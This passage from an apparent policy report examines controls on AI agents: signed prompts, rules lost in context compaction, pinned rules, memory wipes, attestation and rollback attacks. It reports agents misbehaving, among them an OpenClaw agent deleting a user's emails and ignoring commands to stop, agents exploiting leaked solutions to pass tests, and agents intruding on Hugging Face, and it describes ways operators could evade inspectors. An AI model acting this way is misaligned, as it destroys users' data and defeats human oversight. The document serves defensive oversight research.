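This is modest evidence from one agent and one model. Lin and Liu also picked the score most likely to move, which depends closely on the table they had edited. Still, a check of final recommendations would have missed the change, and a small shift could matter if a company uses the scores to rank thousands of applicants.

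A practical approach is to approve a prompt's sections and the rules for assembling them. The company hashes every section and signs a list that gives each section's hash, the condition for including it and its place in the order. The scaffold builds the prompt from this list at start-up and records the finished prompt's hash. If something goes wrong, an investigator can rebuild the exact text.

Reviewers need to be able to read the assembly rules, which is difficult if the rules are scattered through the scaffold's code. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) offers a notation for writing them down, with reusable fragments, loops over earlier turns, and conditions, including one that can end the prompt early.

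Rules that prevent certain parts from loading together also reduce the number of possible prompts. OpenDev has three sections for different model providers and never loads more than one of them. If three of the ten optional parts are mutually exclusive in this way, the number of possible prompts falls from 1,024 to 512 (2⁷ × 4).

Testing can then concentrate on pairs of parts. Lin and Liu note that even testing each pair separately becomes impractical. The agent platform OpenClaw has more than 10,000 user-written skills, which make about 50 million pairs. Lin and Liu suggest sampling, or using methods from software testing that cover many pairs in one test. For ten independent parts, six well-chosen prompts can cover every pair in all four arrangements: both present, both absent, only the first present, and only the second present. At 300 sessions per prompt, that takes 1,800 sessions. The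 method would miss a problem that needs a particular combination of three parts.

The assembly rules must also cover failures. If a section's file is missing, OpenDev skips it and starts with a shorter prompt. If assembly fails entirely, it uses a simpler built-in prompt. This keeps the agent available, but the missing section could contain the safety rules. Under an approval policy, the agent should not start unless someone has approved the shorter prompt too.

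Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refreshes its prompts from a server while it is in use and keeps a local copy as a fallback. Installing a fixed version of Codex therefore doesn't fix the prompt. Mistral's coding agent can select among prompt variants for an experiment, so each variant would need approval before the company compares their results.

Control of an agent's behaviour can also move from the prompt into settings. In Codex, an older prompt contained a written rule about when the agent commits code, and a setting now governs this. Approving only the prompt's text would miss that change, so the approved set has to include the scaffold's code and settings too. It cannot include notes from memory, because nobody knows in advance what an agent will write. The company can keep these notes separate from the signed text and limit them through review or wipes.

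### How often official prompts change

A freeze policy for prompts has to handle regular updates. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed prompts from Anthropic's published archive, which runs from July 2024 to May 2026. They compared 12 dated releases for Claude Sonnet models, covering 11 updates. The average update added or removed 1,319 words, counting a rewritten word as one removed and one added, and made the prompt 362 words longer. For the larger Opus models, the average update added or removed 1,424 words, based on eight updates.

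These changes are large, given that five recent official prompts in the study averaged about 3,080 words. A person can read 1,319 words in under six minutes, so most of the work of approval is repeating the tests. Patsakis and colleagues recommend treating prompts like software, with version numbers and tests that check whether an update breaks something that used to work.

Leaked prompts seem to change even more, and one series of Claude prompts had more than ten times as many words added or removed per step. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating the leaks as the real production history, because they may be incomplete or altered. The official archive is a better guide to how often a company would have to approve a change.

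Leaving a prompt unchanged also carries risk, because the web addresses, dates and model names in it go out of date. One leaked prompt of 34,900 words mentioned 15 model identifiers and six web addresses. If the page at one of those addresses changes, the prompt's hash stays the same. An approval should therefore have an end date, after which someone reads and tests the prompt again.

Approval also has to be fast when a prompt is causing harm. The simplest way to allow this is to keep the previous version approved, so engineers can restore it without a new review. In April 2026, Anthropic took four days to remove the line that had made Claude Code's messages too short. Much of such a delay can come from finding the cause, which is easier with a signed history of changes.

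### The Grok incidents of 2025

The AI company xAI had several public failures with the instructions for its chatbot Grok in 2025. Two involved edits that the company said it had not authorised, and one followed changes that the company itself had released.

xAI left Grok's system prompt open to the public, and in February users of X noticed an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the edit after users pointed it out.

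On May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated company policy. Whoever made the edit got around an existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

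Signing could have blocked both edits if the servers had refused any prompt without a second person's signature and the editor could not have used that person's key. The May incident is the clearer case for signing because the company's rules required review, but its systems still accepted an unreviewed prompt.

The July failure was different because xAI had changed the prompt itself, so the new prompt could have carried a valid signature. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend the company updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

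xAI's own explanation was a faulty software update on July 7. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said the update had unexpectedly brought a set of deprecated instructions into use, and that it was live for 16 hours. The public prompt change and the old instructions may both have contributed. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed its prompt changes after the posts. The company also removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

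If xAI's explanation is right, approving the visible prompt would not have been enough, because another part of the software added the text that caused the trouble. A check on the fully assembled prompt could have caught that text, as long as the old instructions were no longer in the approved set. Catching the new public instruction would have required better testing, since it was authorised.

The measures from May were in place or under way by July and did not prevent this. Publishing prompts lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, but often only after release, and the company chooses what to publish. Patsakis and colleagues compared five official Claude prompts with leaked versions and found that the leaked ones were 6.6 times as long on average, mostly because of extra material on tools. Publishing a prompt also does not prove that it is the one running. That requires separate evidence,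 such as attestation.

### When a rule drops out of the context

Even if all these checks succeed at start-up, the rule can disappear later. In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete from a crowded inbox, but to take no action without confirmation. This had worked on a smaller test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting emails and ignored messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it. By Yue's account, the large inbox had triggered compaction, and the resulting summary had lost the instruction to wait.

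*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in 1,323 simulated episodes with seven models and nine rules. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The agent then did unrelated work, the software compacted the context, and a user asked for something the rule prohibited.

As long as the full rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes on average. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models never received a rule, they took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes.

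The missing rule, rather than the length of the session, was the main cause of violations. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule, but the violation rate was 38% when the summary dropped it. Chen also edited one model's summaries by hand, and the rate at which it took the prohibited action fell from 60% without the rule to 0% with the rule put back.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for organisational policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, and by 6 points for hard safety norms, such as bans on deleting a production database or reading secret keys. Models are already trained to refuse many requests that would break the safety norms, so they often refuse even when the written rule is gone, but they have no such training for a company's own rules. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions would therefore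 miss most of the problem.

Compliance also depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek. A company that approves a prompt for one model should also approve the model and instructions that produce the summaries that model works from.

Chen's summaries were short, which made the loss worse. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. The problem also appeared outside Chen's own test software. One model's violations rose from 0% to 65% with the summarising memory of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. These figures fit the earlier finding that Claude Code's summaries kept only about half of the safety rules in a different test.

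Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it increased them by 50 points when the rule was in an instruction from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in text returned by a tool. This is a reason to put important rules in the approved system prompt. Yue typed the instruction to wait for confirmation into the conversation, so approving OpenClaw's standing prompts would not have protected it.

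### Keeping rules pinned

Chen's remedy is to *pin* the rule. The scaffold keeps a copy outside the part of the context that it summarises, restores it word for word after each compaction, and checks that it is present. In the main test, pinning used about 47 tokens and brought the violation rate back to 0% for all seven models. In a larger run with five of them, the upper bound of the confidence interval for the violation rate was 1.4%.

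Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full context, so pinning did not make them too cautious. One pinned rule takes up less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token context, but 200 rules of the same length would take up 9,400 tokens. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was among 15 others but did not test hundreds.

Violations of the pinned rule rose to 17% when a recent message falsely claimed the operator's authority to lift it. Labelling the rule as one that messages could not override reduced this to 10%. The rule and the false message are both text in the same context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish genuine claims of authority from false ones. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need a separate channel that text in the context cannot imitate.

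A signed approved set can supply part of that channel. The scaffold can check the signature on a rule change before replacing the pinned copy, and it can ignore any message that merely announces a change. Such a message may still influence the model, so the company should enforce its most important rules in code where it can. For example, an email tool that accepts only company addresses will reject an outside address regardless of the model's output.

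Many rules are too vague for code to check. Code can compare an address with a list, but it cannot easily decide whether an email is tactful or a discount is fair. Pinning at least keeps such rules in the model's context if they are written down. It cannot preserve an unwritten expectation, such as the programmer's assumption on day 1 that the agent would resume running the billing tests once the database was working.

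## What do these limits cost in capability?

After a wipe, an agent has to relearn what its notes recorded and spend time and tokens on files that earlier instances had already read. An approval rule causes delays, because an engineer who writes a better instruction cannot use it until a second person has tested and signed it. An agent that starts every session with no record of earlier ones cannot do some tasks at all, such as keeping a promise that another instance made to a customer.

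The best measurements concern relearning and rereading, because researchers can run the same agent twice, once with its memory and once without.

### GitHub's comparison

GitHub ran such a comparison on developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) when it had memory and 83% when it did not, so the share left unmerged was about two-fifths lower with memory. The effect on Copilot's code reviewer was smaller, with 77% of the feedback on its comments positive with memory and 75% without. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

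In a separate test on past pull requests, GitHub let agents fill the memory from older tasks and deliberately included many notes from abandoned work. Memory still raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

These figures measure one product's memory of short facts about a repository. Agents without that memory could still read the code, so the seven-point difference reflects only the loss of those facts, not the loss of prompts, working files or a half-finished task. A monthly wipe would probably reduce performance by less than seven points, since the agent would spend most of each month with a partly refilled memory.

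### The same agent with and without memory

Results on benchmarks vary more. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents wrote short lessons after each task, whether they had completed it or failed, and the software retrieved the most relevant lessons for the next task. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, three models completed more tasks with these lessons and took fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, went from 9.7 steps per task to 8.3.

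*Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) prepares an agent's memory before the agent does any real work. One agent invents practice tasks and another attempts them. When the second agent fails, a model writes a piece of advice, and the software keeps it only if the agent then succeeds three times in a row with the advice in its context. The finished collection of advice never changes, and the scaffold gives all of it to the agent at the start of each task.

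Edy and colleagues compared this fixed collection with other kinds of memory, including ReasoningBank and ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). ACE keeps a playbook of strategies and revises it in small steps. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in each study. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method, stores routines from successful tasks.

| Kind of memory | Model | Tasks | Without memory | With memory | Change in points |
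|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 40.5% | 48.8% | +8.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Websites | 46.7% | 53.9% | +7.2 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites | 41.7% | 46.3% | +4.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites | 41.7% | 40.8% | −0.9 |
| Daedalus | GPT-5.4-mini | Everyday apps | 44.3% | 60.2% | +15.9 |
| Daedalus | GPT-5.4-mini | Retail customer service | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
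| Daedalus | GPT-5.6 Luna | Business workflows | 31.7% | 36.0% | +4.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.6 Luna | Business workflows | 31.7% | 26.3% | −5.4 |
| ReasoningBank | GPT-5.6 Luna | Business workflows | 31.7% | 19.1% | −12.6 |

The changes of four and five points on business workflows could be noise, but ReasoningBank's loss is too large to be noise. In the same study, ACE raised success on everyday apps by 16 points, so a method that works well in one setting can fail in another.

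The Daedalus results matter most for limits on drift, because a person can read a fixed collection of advice once, approve it like any other part of the prompt, and forbid agents to add to it. On the app and customer-service tasks, the collection did not raise the cost of running the agent, which needed fewer turns. Advice prepared with one model also helped others, and GPT-5.4-mini gained as much from advice prepared with Qwen models as from its own. But advice prepared in advance cannot cover what changes later, such as a database that stops running on day 1.

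Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested learning on the job instead. Each of their six kinds of task contains a regularity that an agent can discover only by working through the sequence, such as the habits of a poker opponent or the odd naming scheme of a database. They measured how much of the possible improvement an agent achieved:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

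The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history, achieved 25.4%. It learned to forecast sales and monitor radio signals, but gained almost nothing on codebase work, poker or studies of disease. Elaborate memory systems did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gave a 20.1% gain at $18.40 a run, while ACE gave 8.6% at $62.80.

### Lost time and lost quality

An agent that starts fresh may take longer to reach the same result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition the agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem without them.

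A quarter of the way to the deadline, the agents that kept their state led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher when it kept its state, but two stronger models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly lower when they kept theirs. Qin and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, so the small differences are weak evidence. The results still suggest that resets lower performance most when time is short, and that they may have little effect on the final quality of strong models' work.

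*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra work agents do when they have to reread material after a reset. Agents worked through up to 40 issues from one code repository, or up to 20 personal-assistant tasks, either in one continuing session or with a fresh start for each task. In continuing sessions they produced 20–60% fewer output tokens, and on the coding issues they inspected 24–32% fewer files. Accuracy hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average in continuing sessions. Continuing may save less money than the drop in output tokens suggests, because a model in a long session has more history to process at every step.

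On the assistant tasks, the saving began with the second task. If relearning is that quick, occasional wipes are cheap. Suppose an agent needs 1 unit of output for its first task after a wipe and 0.6 units for each later one. Over 40 tasks it uses

- 40 units with a wipe before every task
- 4 × (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 25.6 units with a wipe before every tenth task
- 1 + 39 × 0.6 = 24.4 units with no further wipes after the start.

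Wiping memory before every tenth task therefore keeps 92% of the saving. This figure would be lower if agents kept learning for longer. They seemed to do so on the synthetic problems in Qin and colleagues' study, where the benefit of keeping state tended to grow from one problem to the next.

### When memory lowers performance

Agents in the continuing sessions also reused their own mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on the disk, and the agent used it in later tasks even though the user might have more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts stopped at a fixed number succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so other differences may explain part of this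 gap.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents could solve without memory but failed when given memories from other kinds of work. Some memories looked relevant but led the agent to a wrong assumption. Others led it to run superficial checks that made it overconfident, or to follow a good practice that did not suit the task.

Memory can also get worse with use. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, let coding agents manage their own notes over 400 steps of a stream of visual puzzles. All four models improved at first and then declined:

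| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

A full memory wipe at step 400 should help GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, make no difference to GLM, and lower Claude Sonnet 5's score by eight points. Rolling back to the best saved version should help all four, though the operator would need regular tests to identify it. Zhang and colleagues tested neither the wipe nor the rollback. They traced the decline to repeated rewriting of the memory, which dropped details and turned narrow lessons into general rules. In a related test, agents that could keep raw records of past attempts were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense every record.

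Deleting part of an agent's memory may reduce its capability very little. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent solved 39 of 50 new tasks without memory and 47 to 49 with it. Versions that capped the number of stored entries did at least as well as the version that kept everything, so GitHub's expiry of unused entries probably does little harm to capability too.

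Memory can raise agents' success rate by helping them cheat, so success rate alone can overstate its benefit. In a pilot that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the correct solutions in the repository's hidden history. Agents in continuing sessions found them during the early tasks and passed everything by the third task. Agents that started fresh on each task never did this, because each reset removed what they had discovered.

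### Clearing the context and keeping the work

Some developers have deliberately cleared their agents' contexts to get better work from them. In November 2025 Anthropic described a way to build large programs over many sessions. According to a summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, a first agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into files, including a list of features. A coding agent then implements one feature at a time and records its progress. Each new session starts with an empty context and reads these files.

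Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish work too early when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix the problem, because the same session continued with a shortened history. Starting a fresh agent with a structured handover fixed it, but used more tokens, took longer and required a more complicated scaffold.

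The benefit of resets depended on the model. With Opus 4.5 the habit had largely gone, so Anthropic removed the resets and let one session run throughout, with compaction. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the old resets "dead weight" and reports that newer models are much better at working from their own summaries. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup.

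Even newer models do not benefit from keeping everything in context. When Froger and colleagues let sessions on the coding issues hold up to 900,000 tokens of history, all three models did worse than with a smaller context and summaries. Opus 4.6 scored about 7 points lower than with fresh starts, and DeepSeek about 15 points lower.

This evidence supports clearing the context, but in every successful case the next instance could still read the code and a record of progress. If Anthropic had also deleted the feature list, the next agent could not have identified the finished features. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes also raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus, another web-research test, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

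Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that works on the same principle. The scaffold is stateless, and engineers can replace it at any time because a log outside it records every event in the session. After a crash, a new scaffold reads the log and continues from the last event. Replacing the scaffold does nothing to limit drift, however, because the whole log carries over.

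An operator that wants the benefit without the drift can restrict what the progress record contains. A list of features marked "done" or "not done" has little room for the goals or advice that a page of free text can hold. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, recommends storing approved instructions, durable facts and temporary notes separately. A scheduled wipe could then delete only the temporary notes.

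### Waiting for approval

None of these studies timed how long people take to approve a change, so the cost of delay has to come from a calculation. Suppose a new prompt would help a team as much as memory helped GitHub's coding agent, and the team's agents submit 20 pull requests a day. If approval takes five working days, the team loses

20 × 5 × 0.07 = 7 merged pull requests.

Waiting for approval is tolerable for an occasional prompt update, because the agents keep using the old prompt in the meantime. It is a bigger problem when an agent has to stop in the middle of a task. AAIF recommends checkpoints, which save the state of an unfinished job so that it can resume once a person has approved the next step. The approval takes as long as before, but the agent can work on something else while it waits.

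Slow approval also leaves a company with a scaffold built for an older model. If a company had approved Anthropic's resets for Sonnet 4.5 and reviewed its scaffold once a year, it might have kept running them, with their overhead, for months after moving to Opus 4.5. Replacing the model should therefore prompt a review of the scaffold.

Reviewing memory creates a similar delay for each new note. With a weekly review, a note waits three and a half days on average before other sessions can use it, and in the meantime later instances may have to rediscover the same fact several times. Letting low-risk notes through immediately would avoid much of this delay and repeated work.

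### Which work loses most

An agent answering a customer's question about a delivery needs to know the shop's rules and be able to look up the order. It does not have to remember earlier customers, and the ten-point gain on retail tasks came from general advice that never changed. Stateless instances with an approved collection of advice should therefore lose little on short queries. Ding and colleagues point to a harder case, in which a support agent handles one customer's problem across many sessions and several human operators. A case record with fixed fields can preserve what the shop has promised and what remains to be done.

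A month-long software project depends more on its past, but much of that past is already in the code, the tests and the change history. Froger and colleagues found, encouragingly, that two of three models solved about as many issues from a fresh start. However, each issue in their test could be solved independently of the others. On a real project, an agent may need to know why the team rejected a design three weeks earlier, and the code rarely explains this. The company can ask agents to record such reasons in a document that people review with the code.

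Personal assistants stand to lose the most, because much of their value lies in knowing a user's habits and keeping track of open commitments. Herd's comparison with a worker who never learns on the job fits them well. A calendar and a task list can hold the commitments, and users can write and edit a short profile of their preferences, but anything the assistant noticed that nobody wrote down is lost. The assistant tasks in Froger and colleagues' test do not measure this loss, because an agent could complete each one without knowing the user's past.

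A few tasks depend on remembering earlier observations. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent receives 90 radio scans and must report every occupied channel, including those whose transmitters are silent at the moment. The score for each scan is the bandwidth shared by the reported and true channels, divided by the total bandwidth that either covers. Suppose three transmitters use channels 18, 22 and 20 megahertz wide, and the third is silent. An agent that sees only the current scan reports 40 of the 60 megahertz and scores 0.67, however capable it is. A table of frequencies maintained by ordinary software would solve the problem and be much easier to check than an agent's notes.

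| Measure | What it forbids | Work that loses most | How to reduce the loss | Evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic memory wipe | Using notes from before the last wipe | Personal assistants, and projects with many unwritten decisions | Keep a reviewed core, and move lessons into manuals and task lists | Moderate: many comparisons of memory with none, but no trial of scheduled wipes |
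| Stateless or short-lived instances | Carrying notes or a conversation into the next task | Monitoring over time, personal assistants and urgent work | Supply accepted work, a progress list and a fixed collection of advice | Fairly strong for separate tasks, weak for tasks that depend on one another |
| Approved and signed prompts and scaffolds | Using a new version before approval | Products that change often, and any agent that moves to a new model | Keep the old version running, and review the scaffold with each new model | Weak on delay, fairly strong that fixed advice can help |
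| Review of what agents store | Using a note before a reviewer accepts it | Large operations and fast-changing projects | Let low-risk notes through and review the rest in batches | Weak: no measurement of work lost while notes wait |

### Why a firm may not want to go first

Where memory raises output, a firm that gives it up while its competitors keep it falls behind. If GitHub's figures applied to two rival software firms, the one without memory would have to submit about 108 pull requests for every 100 from the other to get the same number merged (90 / 83 ≈ 1.08). It would pay for the extra work itself, but some of the benefit of safer agents would go to others. For instance, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, part of the harm fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran them.

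Let c be what a limit costs the firm, b the harm it prevents to the firm itself, and e the harm it prevents to everyone else. The firm gains from adopting the limit only if b > c, but the limit is worthwhile overall if b + e > c. With c = 5, b = 2 and e = 6, the firm would lose 3 units by adopting the limit, while the world as a whole would gain 3. If its competitors had to adopt the limit too, the firm would still bear the 5-unit cost, but the limit would no longer cause it to lose customers to them.

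GitHub's rollout is an example of this pressure. The company published the higher merge rate as evidence of memory's value, then made the feature the default.

Firms have less reason to avoid memory resets where memory helps little or does harm. A firm that answers short queries loses little by running stateless instances, and a firm whose agents accumulate faulty notes has its own reasons to delete them. Firms that sell personal assistants have the most reason to avoid resets, because customers choose an assistant partly for what it remembers, and a user who has spent a year teaching one assistant has a good reason not to switch to one that forgets.

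## Who could enforce the limits, and how would they check?

Suppose a regulator orders the billing company to empty its agent's memory every Friday. If the company loses customers because the agent forgets, it has a reason to fake compliance. An inspector who finds MEMORY.md empty on Friday evening can't tell from that whether the company has kept a copy in another folder to restore on Monday. Who holds the agent's state mostly determines who can order a wipe and what an inspector can check.

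### Who holds the state

A company that hosts its own agent controls the agent's memory, prompts and logs. GitHub could set a 28-day limit on stored memories for all Copilot users at once because it runs the system that stores them. A regulator can require such a company to delete memory on a schedule, run only approved prompts and log every change. But outsiders depend on what the company shows them, and it could show inspectors compliant servers while running an unapproved scaffold on others.

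Spot checks are a weak remedy. If 10 of a company's 500 servers run an unapproved scaffold and an inspector examines 50 at random, the chance of missing all 10 is about 35%. The inspector also has to draw the sample from a list the company supplies.

A model provider has less control when customers run their own scaffolds. If the billing company writes its own scaffold and buys only the model's answers, the provider still receives the system instruction I, the observation o and the retrieved notes m from the formula for an agent's next action, because the model can use only the text it receives. The provider never receives the whole store M. It can refuse a system prompt that it has not registered and scan m for harmful notes, but it cannot confirm that the customer deleted anything, and it often cannot tell a stored note from a document or something the user typed.

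A customer can get around a rule on system prompts by moving instructions to another part of the request. It can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. A provider that has promised, for privacy, to delete requests soon after answering them cannot notice that the same note reappears every week.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, where the developer receives none of the requests and cannot switch the model off. A licence could require monthly memory wipes, but the developer would probably never learn of a breach. The law can still bind the operator, and an investigator can examine the machine after an accident.

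The parties an agent deals with have more leverage. A bank or a code-hosting site could refuse any agent that does not present evidence of the software and prompt it runs. Most agents could not supply that evidence today. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), most frameworks identify an agent by a name it declares or an access key, with no cryptographic link to its builder, code or prompts.

| Who holds the state | What a rule can require | What outsiders can observe | How an operator can evade it |
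|---|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts its own agent | Scheduled wipes, approved prompts and a log of changes | What the company shows them, and any servers that supply attestation | Keep copies, or run undisclosed servers |
| A customer that runs its own scaffold on a provider's model | Contract terms set by the provider, and legal duties | The provider sees the text of each request but not the store | Move instructions within the request, or use several providers |
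| An operator of an open-weight model on private hardware | Legal duties on the operator | The agent's actions in the outside world, and the machine if someone inspects it | Ignore the rule, unless a bank or website demands evidence |

### How attestation works

Attestation gives an outsider evidence about a computer that someone else controls. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The procedure has three steps:

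1. The hardware measures the software. As a program loads, the protected hardware computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves it. The signed statement usually also covers something new, such as a hash of the current request and answer, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a fresh one.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the hardware maker's or cloud company's certificate, and then looks for the measurement in a published list of approved releases. If it is missing, the outsider sends no data.

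This is stronger than a signature on a prompt file, which shows who approved the text but not which machine is using it. The outsider still has to trust the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud.

Apple built a large public service around this procedure in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Under the design in *Private Cloud Compute*, a server may use a person's data only to answer the request and must delete it afterwards. To keep data from escaping, Apple removed general-purpose logging and the remote shell, which would let staff look inside a running machine. Each server replaces the encryption keys for its data storage at every restart and keeps no copy, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

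Apple also records the measurement of every release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Before sending a request, the user's device encrypts it so that only servers with a listed measurement can read it. An undisclosed server running different software therefore cannot read the request. The inspector with 500 servers to cover had no such protection, because the inspector checked only occasionally, while this check happens with every request.

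Outside researchers can examine the software because Apple publishes its images. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released inspection tools and a virtual research lab. Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so devices may temporarily trust software that no outsider has examined.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA chips, for work that includes agents using tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public ledger of the hardware. For the parts that could leak user data, attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors, so a single compromised vendor could not fake it. The launch was a preview, and the full protections were due to be phased in over the summer.

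### Why a clean server does not prove that the state is gone

Apple's servers don't retain requests, but an agent that uses them can still have a memory, because the user's device can save the conversation and a file of notes and send both with the next request. The agent can also store information through its tools, for example by leaving a note in a calendar it can edit.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security firm, points out that Apple's promise to retain nothing can hold if its servers only answer requests. If Apple used the servers for training, some of the data would persist.

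The larger difficulty for memory wipes is that a company may want to keep its agent's memory. Apple's users want their data deleted, and their own devices decide which servers receive it. The agent's company, by contrast, controls both the memory store and the servers, so it can copy the notes before the attested server reads them. An attested wipe would then prove only that one server erased its copy. It could not rule out copies on computers that the people checking don't know about.

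One partial solution would be to encrypt the memory from the start with a key that exists only inside the protected hardware. The hardware would wipe the memory by destroying the key, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable. Apple's servers do something similar when they restart. Plain-text copies, such as a code comment, an email or a summary that the agent had written elsewhere, would remain readable.

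### Attesting prompts, guardrails and memory

Researchers have begun to apply attestation to agents. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied how someone using another person's agent could check whether its advertised *guardrail*, a filter on what the agent receives or produces, is really running. They put a public program containing the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, which measures the program. The developer's private agent is loaded afterwards and is not measured. The user can then request a signed statement that covers the measurement, the question and the answer.

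In tests with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud, the check caught every altered guardrail, statement and answer. Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $1,700 a year, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about $91 a year, for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent. That difference would matter much more to a hobbyist than to a bank.

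The signed statement does not show whether the agent itself has drifted, because the developer could rewrite the system prompt every day without changing the measurement. An operator could make these changes detectable by having the protected program hash the prompt and include the hash in the statement. An outsider could then compare that hash with the hashes of approved prompts without reading the prompt itself, which the developer may want to keep secret.

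Even then, attestation would show only which prompt and guardrail ran. One content filter in the tests caught just 54% of unsafe material, yet its attestations would still have been valid. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn developers not to advertise attestation as proof of safety. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting instead to whether an agent's observed actions stay within the job that someone authorised. That is closer to what a regulator cares about, but only for rules that someone can state precisely in advance.

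Memory is supposed to change, so an attacker can try to restore an old version, a problem that prompts mostly avoid. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation whose instruction file names the service that may review its confidential code. Version 1 names an outside company, and version 2 withdraws that permission. If an attacker restores version 1, it still passes the signature check, as any withdrawn prompt would. If a record of the latest version is stored next to the file, the attacker can restore an old copy of that too.

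Their system, ElephantAgent, therefore keeps a ledger of hashes in protected hardware on other machines. Before each round of planning and action, a checking program hashes the agent's current memory, instruction files and tool descriptions. The agent proceeds only if the result matches the latest ledger entry. Restoring the old file leaked the confidential code in 10 of 10 trials with no defence, and in 7 to 10 of 10 with each of five other defences, including one that signs every memory entry. Restoring the file never worked with ElephantAgent, which made coding tasks take 2% to 7% longer.

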